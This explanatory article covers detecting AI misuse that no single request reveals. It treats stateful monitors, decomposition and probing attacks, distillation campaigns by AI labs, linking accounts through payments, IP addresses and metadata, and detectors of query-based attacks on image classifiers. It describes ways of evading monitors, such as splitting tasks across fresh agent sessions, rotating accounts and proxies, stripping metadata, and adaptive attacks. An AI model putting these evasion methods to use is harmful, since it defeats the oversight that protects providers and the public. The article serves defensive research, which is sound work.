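# Detecting AI misuse that shows only across many sessions, accounts or employees

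## Why one request may not reveal misuse

Companies that offer AI systems to the public forbid some uses, such as fraud and hacking, and run monitors to find people who break the rules. A monitor is a second system, often a language model itself, that reads exchanges between users and the AI system and flags whatever looks harmful. Most monitors read one exchange or one conversation at a time. That is enough when the text itself shows the harm, as in an outright request for a program that steals passwords. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a recurring pattern in misuse incidents, in which the harm is rarely contained in a single request. A person can make a hundred small requests, each of which many honest people also make, and end up with something that no company would have provided if asked for it directly.

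### Requests, sessions, accounts and campaigns

A request is one message or task that a user sends to an AI system, together with the system's reply. A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a web browser). Each session starts without memory of the others unless the service adds it. An account is the identity under which the service records requests. It does not reliably identify one person, since a person may hold several accounts and an office may share one. A campaign is all the requests that serve one actor's goal, across any number of sessions and accounts.

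The provider, the company that runs the AI system, can read requests, sessions and accounts in its logs, but it has to infer campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, likely run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and produced comments and images blaming data centres for rising household electricity bills. The same accounts also asked ChatGPT to remove hyperlinks from text and format data for worksheets. Those requests were also part of the campaign, but anyone working on a spreadsheet might have sent them.

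### Stateless and stateful monitors

A stateless monitor judges each request or session on its own. In the standard design that Brown and colleagues describe, a language model reads the new request along with the conversation so far and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the provider refuses the request or looks at it more closely. Otherwise, the request goes through, and the score does not affect how the next session is judged. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent people.

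A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to assess new ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses "state" more narrowly, to mean the earlier messages of one conversation. A monitor that rereads a whole conversation and then discards it is still stateless for the purpose of detecting misuse across sessions.

Brown and colleagues tested how much harder an attack is to detect when it is spread across sessions. In their attack, one program splits a hacking exercise into parts and gives each part to a separate AI agent, with a fresh session and a task description that reads like routine engineering. They ran the same monitor, with the same instructions, on this attack and on an older kind that feeds all the parts into one session. With the threshold set so that the monitor flagged few innocent sessions, it caught the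 single-session attack almost every time and the multi-session attack about 20% of the time.

The exercises were security puzzles from a public test set, which the researchers treated as forbidden only for the test. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how often real criminals get caught. A stronger monitor would probably do better, but no reader of a single session can find a purpose that is absent from it.

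### Four patterns

Probing means sending many varied requests to learn where a system's safeguards begin and end. Take a single question about a toxic chemical, which the system refuses to answer. The person asking may be a chemistry student, a novelist, or a parent who has found an unlabelled bottle under the sink, and the provider has little reason to look further. When the same question comes back in its three-hundredth rewording, it does. The single request lacks the repetition. Six testers whom Brown and colleagues set to attack their own monitor made more than 100,000 attempts over two months, across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs, and those who tried to talk the model past its safeguards went on recycling variants of the same attacks after switching to a new ID. (The testers had permission and could watch the monitor's scores, so people with something to lose may behave differently.)

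Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues require that the parts together be enough to achieve the harmful goal and that no part be enough alone. Their test cases have three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. A single request therefore may not show the combined purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for building blocks of code instead, probably to assemble them elsewhere. OpenAI puts many such requests in a "gray zone" because translating a text, changing some code or making a website can be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

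When a dangerous question is broken into sub-questions, the parts can be hard to tell from harmless ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on sub-questions drawn both from dangerous questions that well-guarded models refuse and from questions that the models answer freely. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same kind of attack raised the AUC to 0.76. Similar training brought it to 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards.

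People may also split a harmful plan across several requests without meaning to hide it. Brown and colleagues cite press reports on the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may have been hiding his plan or just asking each question as it came up, and the logs would look much the same either way.

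Some acts are harmful only in large numbers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's design or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks on advertisements so that somebody collects the fees. A single click looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need to see the volume of clicks to tell them apart. Scoring every click and combining the scores doesn't help, because a classifier reduces each interaction to a single number, and ten thousand numbers close to zero still give a violation rate close to zero.

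High volume alone is weak evidence of misuse, since honest companies also automate their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is illicit when it breaks the provider's terms. One typical prompt, which Anthropic concedes may look benign, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with real data. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Probing and distillation both involve repeating similar requests, but a prober wants to learn what the system will refuse, while a distiller wants many ordinary answers.

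A single request may not reveal insider misuse because it doesn't show the person's role. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. CISA includes carelessness and accidents among insider threats, but the concern here is mainly with people who misuse their access. Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant to summarise every customer contract due for renewal this year. That is routine for a sales manager, but it should raise a question if it comes from a technician who resigned last week, even though the wording is identical and the technician's login does open the files. Telling the two apart requires staff records and knowledge of what each person usually asks for. An insider who takes one contract a day will not stand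 out on any single day.

### A worked example: the fraudulent job applications

Brown and colleagues (2025) illustrate the case for stateful monitoring with a fraud that OpenAI uncovered. They describe the harmful task as securing a remote job under a fake identity, which the people behind the fraud split into requests that a model would readily answer.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) lists requests that followed the course of a hiring process. The operators asked for résumés and cover letters, often tailored to a particular job listing. A stateless monitor would rightly give a cover letter a low score, because honest applicants ask for the same thing all the time. During interviews, the operators asked for plausible answers to technical and behavioural questions, as a nervous candidate might. Once an applicant appeared to have got the job, the operators asked for help with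 writing code and messages to coworkers, which office workers use these systems for every day.

Other requests were more unusual. The operators invented more people to serve as references for the applicants. They wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would keep a company laptop at home or lend their identity for a background check. They also wanted cover stories for avoiding video calls, working irregular hours, and logging in from countries the employer did not allow. A careful reader might question any of these requests, though a shy employee could also want an excuse to keep the camera off.

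Taken together, the requests make sense only as an attempt to get somebody hired as a person who does not exist. An honest applicant has no need to invent a referee or find a stranger to house the laptop. Even the cover letter, which is not evidence of misuse on its own, becomes evidence when read with the other requests.

OpenAI banned dozens of accounts over the scheme. It could see only a small part of the operators' activity and could not determine their location or nationality, so it described the activity only as consistent with publicly reported schemes linked to North Korea. That June it published a second case study, again titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), on what appeared to be several such campaigns. This time it could distinguish two types of operator. Core operators automated the résumés and looked for recruits, while likely contractors filled in applications and wrote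 messages asking about their pay. Monitoring one contractor's account, even for months, might have revealed only what looked like a busy job-seeker.

In the June study, OpenAI said that using AI at every step had probably made the operators more efficient and had certainly made them more exposed. That exposure depends on their staying with one provider. By October 2025, OpenAI reported that more and more of the actors it disrupted appeared to use several companies' models, in which case each company sees only part of the activity.

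### How to measure a monitor

Four measures recur in the research. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, and people are misusing 20 of them. A monitor flags 64 accounts, of which 15 are misused and 49 are innocent.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common misuse is in the traffic before any detection | 20 of 1,000 accounts, or 2% |
| Recall | The share of real misuse that the monitor catches | 15 of 20, or 75% |
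| False positive rate | The share of innocent cases that the monitor flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are real misuse | 15 of 64, or about 23% |

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, most of the flagged accounts here belong to innocent people, because there are so many more innocent accounts. The rarer the misuse, the lower the precision. Laboratory tests tend to hide this because they include far more misuse than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues, who call misuse "a rare event in the real world", therefore cap the false positive rate (at 10% in their case) and report the recall a monitor achieves under that cap, because neither number depends on how much misuse the test set contains.

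The measured detection rate also depends on what researchers count. Brown and colleagues (2026) treat a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests. If the monitor blocks one request in a campaign of 40 harmful requests, recall is 100% per campaign but 2.5% per request. That block might come only after the other 39 requests had gone through, so they also count how many steps an attacker completes before the first block. They report the false positive rate per conversation, which slightly understates the risk to users who hold many conversations, because each conversation is another chance to be wrongly flagged.

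### From scattered requests to a decision

To catch misuse that no single request reveals, a provider or an employer has to link, accumulate, compare, review and act, roughly in that order. Linking means finding evidence that separate requests or accounts belong to the same actor. Anthropic identified the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 by joining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues (2025) assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable identity, and acknowledge that attackers may try to escape by rotating accounts. If the provider mistakenly links the accounts of two strangers, every later step treats their combined activity as one person's.

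Next, the monitor has to keep its scores after each session ends so that weak signals can accumulate. It also has to compare those signals with a baseline, which is the normal pattern of activity for that person or group, or with other accounts. Forty cover letters in a day, for example, is a lot for one job-seeker but not for a careers service.

The remaining cases are still only suspicions, so someone has to read the evidence. In the system that Sumers and colleagues describe, a language model writes a short summary of each of a user's interactions and then summarises those summaries. A reviewer at Anthropic starts with the resulting report. If it seems to show a breach of the rules, the reviewer reads the original requests that the report cites, along with a random sample. If the breach is real, Anthropic warns the user or bans the account. In the job-application case, OpenAI also shared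 what it had learned about the networks with other companies and the authorities.

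## Linking requests to a person or group

To judge a campaign as a whole, a provider first needs linkage, the evidence that ties the campaign's requests together. Some of this evidence comes from the text of the requests, because accounts that keep asking for similar things may be working together. The rest comes from records that online services already keep, such as who paid and where the traffic came from. These records can mislead a provider into treating strangers who happen to share something as one actor, or treating one actor as several because its accounts have nothing visible in common.

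### Records that connect requests

The most obvious link is the account, along with the name, email address and phone number that the user gave at sign-up. But an account may have many users. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US government advisory, describes firms that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. An account can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes intruders who stole a company's API key (the code that lets a program send requests under an account) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those attacks would have been logged under the name of the key's owner.

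Payment details are stronger evidence, since people rarely let strangers use their bank cards. If forty accounts pay with the same card, somebody is probably running them together, though a school may have bought the subscriptions for its teachers. Payment details won't connect the accounts if each has its own virtual card, a number that a bank or payment firm issues without a physical card. If a card is stolen, it identifies only the person it was stolen from.

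An IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, shows roughly where a request came from. Accounts that share an address may belong to one person, but people in the same household or office usually share one too, and mobile operators put many subscribers behind a single address. It is just as easy to mistake one person for several, because the same person has different addresses at home and at work. Some traffic also passes through residential proxies, which relay it over the connections of ordinary homes, so the provider sees the address of a household that may know nothing about the traffic.

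Device and client data describe the machine and software that sent the request, such as the operating system or the version of a coding tool. An unusual combination that recurs across hundreds of accounts suggests that one person set them all up. A common combination is weak evidence of a link, because thousands of people use the same laptop model and an up-to-date browser. One person who uses both a laptop and a phone looks like two people. Sometimes the request itself reveals which software sent it. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek identified users of certain coding tools by checking for particular strings in what they sent.

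Timing can link accounts that have no other records in common. If two hundred accounts start, pause and stop together, one program probably controls them. But students with the same deadline also log on together, and many companies schedule automated jobs on the hour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports other warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage. Round-the-clock use mainly indicates automation, which honest businesses also use.

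Request metadata is the information sent with a request besides its text, such as the key or the labels that client software adds. It can be specific enough to point to individual employees, as it did in Anthropic's case, but the sender controls much of it. According to Help Net Security, the agencies found that operators remove identifying information before sending a request, and the agencies treat a sudden change in identifying metadata as a warning sign in itself.

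Many people use a model through another business's product. The business buys access to the model and passes on their requests, sometimes with an identifier for each end user. If that identifier is stable, the provider can follow one customer of the business without blaming the others. If it is missing, thousands of unrelated users look like one busy account. If the business creates a new identifier for every session, one person's sessions appear to come from different people. Services called aggregators offer several companies' models through one connection, and NSA, CISA and FBI warn of aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata.

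Because each record is unreliable, providers combine them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds are 1 to 10,000 that one actor runs two given accounts, and that such a pair is 100 times as likely as two strangers' accounts to share an IP address. A shared address raises the odds to 1 to 100, so nearly all pairs with a common address still belong to strangers. If the two accounts also share a payment card, and this is 1,000 times as likely when one actor runs both, the odds become 10 to 1. Multiplying like this is valid only if the two signals are independent, and often they aren't. Colleagues in a small firm share both an address and a company card because they work together, so the shared card should raise the odds by much less than a factor of 1,000.

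### The distillation case of February 2026

Anthropic combined several of these signals in a case it disclosed on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced over 16 million exchanges. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach alone. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services that resell access.

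Anthropic had to link the accounts to each other and then to a particular laboratory. In DeepSeek's case, which involved over 150,000 exchanges, the accounts showed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads work over many accounts to get more of it through and attract less attention. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

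Moonshot's campaign of over 3.4 million exchanges was harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was responsible for most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed this campaign using metadata and traces of the infrastructure behind the requests, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. The campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A sudden switch is weak evidence of linkage by itself, because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

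Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its conclusions because it did not publish the underlying records. If the metadata did match named employees, an innocent explanation is hard to find, though someone could in principle have forged the metadata. It is harder to judge how much of the traffic came from the laboratories. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A provider that links accounts because they share a proxy will group those customers with the laboratory. Anthropic does not say how many unrelated customers were behind the 24,000 accounts.

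Other providers have reported similar activity. According to The Hacker News, Google disclosed earlier that month that it had disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models through more than 100,000 prompts.

### Seven laboratories by September

In its September report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including four new names, Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 each, which would stand out on most services. Xiaomi's campaign was much less conspicuous. Anthropic counted over 400,000 exchanges across more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. A service that monitored only the volume of each account would have had no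 reason to flag them.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which weaken three of the links described above. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories were customers of the same proxy services. Linking those accounts was correct because one service ran them, but assigning all their traffic to Alibaba would have been wrong. Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy activity to a specific organisation so it can act against the organisation instead of banning accounts one by one.

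In other cases, the person who wrote a request had nothing to do with the distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. The proxy network that Moonshot used had 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers did not know one another, and their requests had no common purpose. The requests were connected because Moonshot passed them on and kept at least some of the replies for training.

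Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Linking accounts would not have led to SenseTime through those transcripts, because the accounts belonged to other people. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own or any other Chinese models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect training data. That is plausible, but a reseller might also choose those models because customers in China have trouble getting them elsewhere.

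Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic described to two US senators 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba. That count covers 22 April to 5 June and overlaps with the September count for only about five weeks, so the two do not contradict each other.

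Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper reported on the letter on 25 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about technological hegemony and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, in September. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to the fraud and the lack of permission.

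In their September advisory, the US agencies made a similar accusation against five companies on Anthropic's list and against StepFun, which is not on it. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, citing Reuters, reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". A foreign ministry spokesperson called the allegations false.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it can include only the harvesting Anthropic can detect. It measures the reduction in harvested data, not how often Anthropic links accounts correctly.

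### When the records look the same

Distillation is relatively easy to link to a person or group because it takes many requests, which leave many records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, explains that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. Somebody who splits a harmful task into three parts needs only three answers, and so leaves far fewer records to link.

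*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider can still do when an actor's accounts show no connection. It distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect under its own account and metadata rules. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. If three colleagues share an account but keep their work separate, they are three access coalitions, but their requests form one linkable group. One person with three unconnected accounts is a single access coalition whose requests form three linkable groups.

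In their central argument, they compare two worlds. Suppose that a harmful program needs three pieces of code, A, B and C, which honest programmers also ask for, and that three accounts request one piece each. In the first world, the accounts belong to three strangers who each use the answer in their own work. In the second, one person collects the answers and assembles them on a private computer, where the service cannot see it. By assumption, the service's records are identical in both worlds, down to the wording, the accounts and the order of the requests. A monitor's decisions depend only on those records, and perhaps on a random draw, so it makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, it misses the attack in the second world, and if it blocks one, it turns away an innocent person in the first.

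A more capable monitor does not get around this. Sun and colleagues prove that the argument also covers anything the service can compute from the same records, including embeddings, classifier scores and the model's own draft answers. Such processing can bring out information already in the records, but it cannot add information about what people do with the answers later.

The conclusion depends on the records being identical. They were not identical in the distillation cases, because Anthropic could use payment methods, timing and metadata. Nobody knows how often real campaigns leave no usable trace, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data are not enough to find out.

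A provider that cannot tell attackers from honest users can still stop attacks by blocking some of both, and the paper works out the price. It grants the monitor unlimited computing power, the full history of requests and perfect knowledge of what each request provides. A harmful task fails if any necessary piece is missing. The cheapest way to stop it is therefore to block every request for the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests that the monitor would have to block to stop every task in this way, and let B be the number that it is prepared to block on average. If every request gets a single attempt, the lowest success rate to which the monitor can hold the attacker is

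max(0, 1 − B/D)

False blocks therefore rise in proportion to protection. If the monitor blocks half of D, half of the attacks still succeed. In the simplest version of the researchers' test, 91 harmful tasks consisted of 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. To stop every task, the monitor had to block 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%.

A monitor denies fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. When the honest requests for a piece of an attack kept coming from the same established group, the monitor could allow that group and be stricter with newcomers. It then stopped every attack while denying about 0.8% of the matched benign requests, which ask for the same functions as the attack but for an innocent purpose. When each honest user also appeared as a newcomer, stopping every attack meant denying 17.54% of these requests. A history of ordinary use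 is therefore valuable evidence, but the 0.8% figure assumes a single attempt, and protection weakens when people can try again after a block.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on the same 91 tasks, which were synthetic hacking-related programming jobs that ran only in a sandbox. They also used 11,393 matched benign requests and a large body of ordinary background traffic. To be usable, a policy could deny at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the background traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits. The ten included a baseline with no defence and a privileged policy that knew exactly which function each request would provide. The table gives selected results from the main test, in which each request had one attempt. Its last row is a reference point outside the ten.

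| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests denied | Background requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests, judged with each new one | 97.64% | 0.641% | 0.135% |
| Exact knowledge of functions, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy with the running summary was the best real monitor that stayed within the caps. An adaptation of the clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues (2026), which compares activity across accounts, blocked nothing at the setting the researchers chose by calibration. In a separate check, two simple policies stopped most or all attacks within the caps, which confirmed that the test could detect a working defence. They lost that advantage once blocked requests could be retried.

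Five of the eight scoring methods separated the functions that the attacks needed from background traffic with an AUC of at least 0.969, but they did not identify whose answers someone would combine. In the main test, no policy within the caps blocked attack requests at a reliably higher rate than matched benign ones.

A 1% cap may be too strict, because matched requests may be only a small part of what honest people ask. If they made up one in a thousand honest requests, the policy that denied 22.34% of them would deny only about 2 in every 10,000 honest requests. However, those refusals would repeatedly affect the same people, presumably programmers with legitimate security work. The true share is unknown, because the matched requests in the experiment were machine-generated variants and do not show how often real users ask for the same functions.

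### Verified identity, scoped authorisation and costly accounts

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs either information from outside the request records or a limit on what people can obtain and combine. They note that every such measure restricts access to some degree.

Identity verification can link accounts that share no card, address or device if the same passport was used to verify them. In the two-world example, the provider would learn that one person held all three accounts, but it would still miss three friends who pooled their answers. Anthropic can require verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups in February, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.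 Verifying only suspicious accounts spares most users an identity check, but the provider cannot use verification to link accounts that never looked suspicious.

Checking everyone's identity documents would cover those accounts but considerably reduce privacy. It would exclude people without accepted documents, such as some refugees, and deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. A passport also doesn't prove who is typing. The people behind the fraudulent job applications recruited real people to lend their identities for background checks.

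Scoped authorisation means permission for a particular user to use a particular capability, usually for a stated purpose. If a provider restricts who can get the most dangerous piece, it no longer has to work out who is combining the pieces. Anthropic says it has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. That fits the idea that restricted access works, though distillers may have had enough to gain from the models open to them. Users with no institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers or students, lose out. Authorisation also does little to stop approved users from misusing their permission.

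A fee, deposit or waiting period for each new account makes it harder for one person to pose as many, though it doesn't identify anyone. Someone who wants a thousand accounts has to meet the requirement a thousand times, rather than once like an honest user. A provider can also limit what new accounts can do until they have built up a history. Anthropic did this in a small way with its Fable 5.1 model by preventing new API accounts from altering the instructions and messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation.

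Such costs burden some users more than others. With a deposit of $20 per account, a person who split a harmful task among three accounts would pay $60. A pool of 5,000 accounts would require $100,000, which a large company could easily afford and a fraudster could charge to stolen cards. The same deposit might keep out a student in a poor country or anyone without a bank card.

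## Signals that someone is testing the limits

A provider that cannot tell who is behind an account can still look at how the account's requests relate to one another. Someone who wants to learn what a filter blocks has to submit a request, see whether it gets through and try again. These attempts form a pattern, even when no single one looks alarming. Honest users produce much of the same pattern, so the provider also has to decide how much of it should raise suspicion.

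### What probing leaves in the logs

The most obvious sign is many nearly identical requests, such as one question repeated with a new opening, a synonym or an altered spelling. A monitor can find them by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, then measuring how close each new request is to earlier ones.

Frequent refusals are another signal. An ordinary user may go months without one, but a prober gets them constantly, because probers learn little about where the limit is from requests that the system readily answers. For the same reason, a prober's requests tend to score near the filter's decision boundary, the score at which it switches from allowing to blocking. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.8. Most people's requests score close to 0, so an account with sixty requests between 0.7 and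 0.9 is unusual, even if the filter blocked only half of them. To notice this, the provider has to store the scores as well as the filter's decisions.

After a refusal, most people give up or explain what they wanted, but someone testing the limits changes one detail and sends the request again, perhaps hundreds of times. If the attempts arrive at even intervals through the night, a program is probably sending them.

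Honest people produce most of these signs as well, roughly as follows.

| Sign | Curious user | Teacher | Paid tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many near-copies | A handful, after a poor answer | Yes, when writing versions of an exercise | Yes, in large numbers |
| High share of refusals or flags | For an evening | Yes, on subjects such as drugs or extremism | Yes |
| Requests near the boundary | Sometimes | Yes, on the same subjects | Yes, on purpose |
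| Small changes after a refusal | Two or three | Yes, to rescue a lesson plan | Yes |
| Machine-like volume or timing | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

A paid tester produces all five signs because the job is to probe the system. The signs can show that somebody is testing the system but not why, so good-faith researchers need separate protection. Persistence helps to distinguish a prober from a curious user, who soon loses interest. Reuse of the same variants on new accounts also helps, and Brown and colleagues (2026) look for it by comparing accounts.

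### Near-copies of a picture

Researchers first built detectors of this kind for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier misname a picture by changing it so slightly that people barely notice. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier may have to try thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture to find one that works.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for those attempts instead of judging each picture alone. Their detector keeps a history of each account's recent requests. A neural network, the encoder, turns every picture x into a list of 256 numbers, E(x). The researchers trained it to give a rotated or brightened copy nearly the same numbers as the original. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier pictures from the same account,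 x₁ to x₅₀, and averages the distances:

d(x) = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖) / 50

If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that 0.1% of the pictures in a standard collection would set off the alarm if someone sent them in random order.

The researchers then ran two known attacks. One needed about 14,700 requests to produce a single doctored picture and set off 288 alarms. The other needed about 325,000 requests and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 requests. The researchers suggest clearing an account's history after each alarm, and the detector then needs 50 more pictures before it can compare again, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could. Both attacks eventually succeeded, but only because the experiment let them continue, whereas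 a real attacker would have needed a new account after every alarm.

### The spread of distances

Juuti and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, studied people who copy a classifier by training their own model on its answers, much as distillers do with language models. They want to cover many different pictures, so their requests need not be nearly identical. PRADA therefore uses the distribution of all the distances between a client's requests.

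For each new picture, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier picture that received the same label. (To save time, it compares the new picture only with a selection of the earlier ones.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely a set of numbers follows the bell-shaped normal distribution:

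W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ reflect what a normal distribution would produce. A W near 1 means the distances fit a normal distribution well. Honest clients usually score close to 1 because the differences between their pictures vary naturally. Many copiers create new pictures by moving a fixed step away from old ones, so the same few distances recur and W falls. PRADA raises an alarm when W drops below a chosen threshold.

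On a classifier of handwritten digits, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA caught two methods of copying the model after 120 and 130 requests and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms on simulated honest clients. On a classifier of traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one method entirely. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that method after 440 requests, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes honest clients such as a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, and these sequences set off many false alarms at the higher threshold. Chen and colleagues' false positive rate, also 0.1%, may be optimistic for a similar reason, because they calculated it for unrelated pictures in random order.

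### How the detectors held up

Both detectors keep a separate history for each client, so an attacker can weaken them by using many accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. They also estimated that an attacker using one account could hide the pattern by sending three to ten dummy requests for every useful one. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA barely reacts when the attacker uses natural pictures instead of artificial ones.

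*Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that reduces each picture to a set of short fingerprints and compares them with fingerprints of pictures from all users, so changing accounts does not help an attacker avoid detection. It often raised an alarm after a handful of requests and clearly outperformed Chen and colleagues' detector. Because a match may involve two unrelated users, it rejects the request instead of closing the account.

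*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later found, however, that attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded almost every time against four such detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. The original tests of those two detectors had also included attackers who disguised their requests, but the disguises were less effective.

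Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed why a better threshold cannot fully solve the problem. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each number that describes a picture and treats two pictures as copies if they round to the same values. If a single number describes the picture, the detection rate can be at most

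1 − 2(1 − Φ(1/(2β)))(1 − f)

where f is the false positive rate, β is the typical size of the attacker's changes (their standard deviation), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With f at 1%, the limit is about 69% when β is 0.5 and about 39% when β is 1. Variations that are further apart are harder to catch, and catching more of them means accepting more false alarms. Experiments with Blacklight and another detector on large image collections showed the same trade-off. Larger changes also tend to be less useful to the attacker, which is why similarity detectors work at all.

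### From pictures to text

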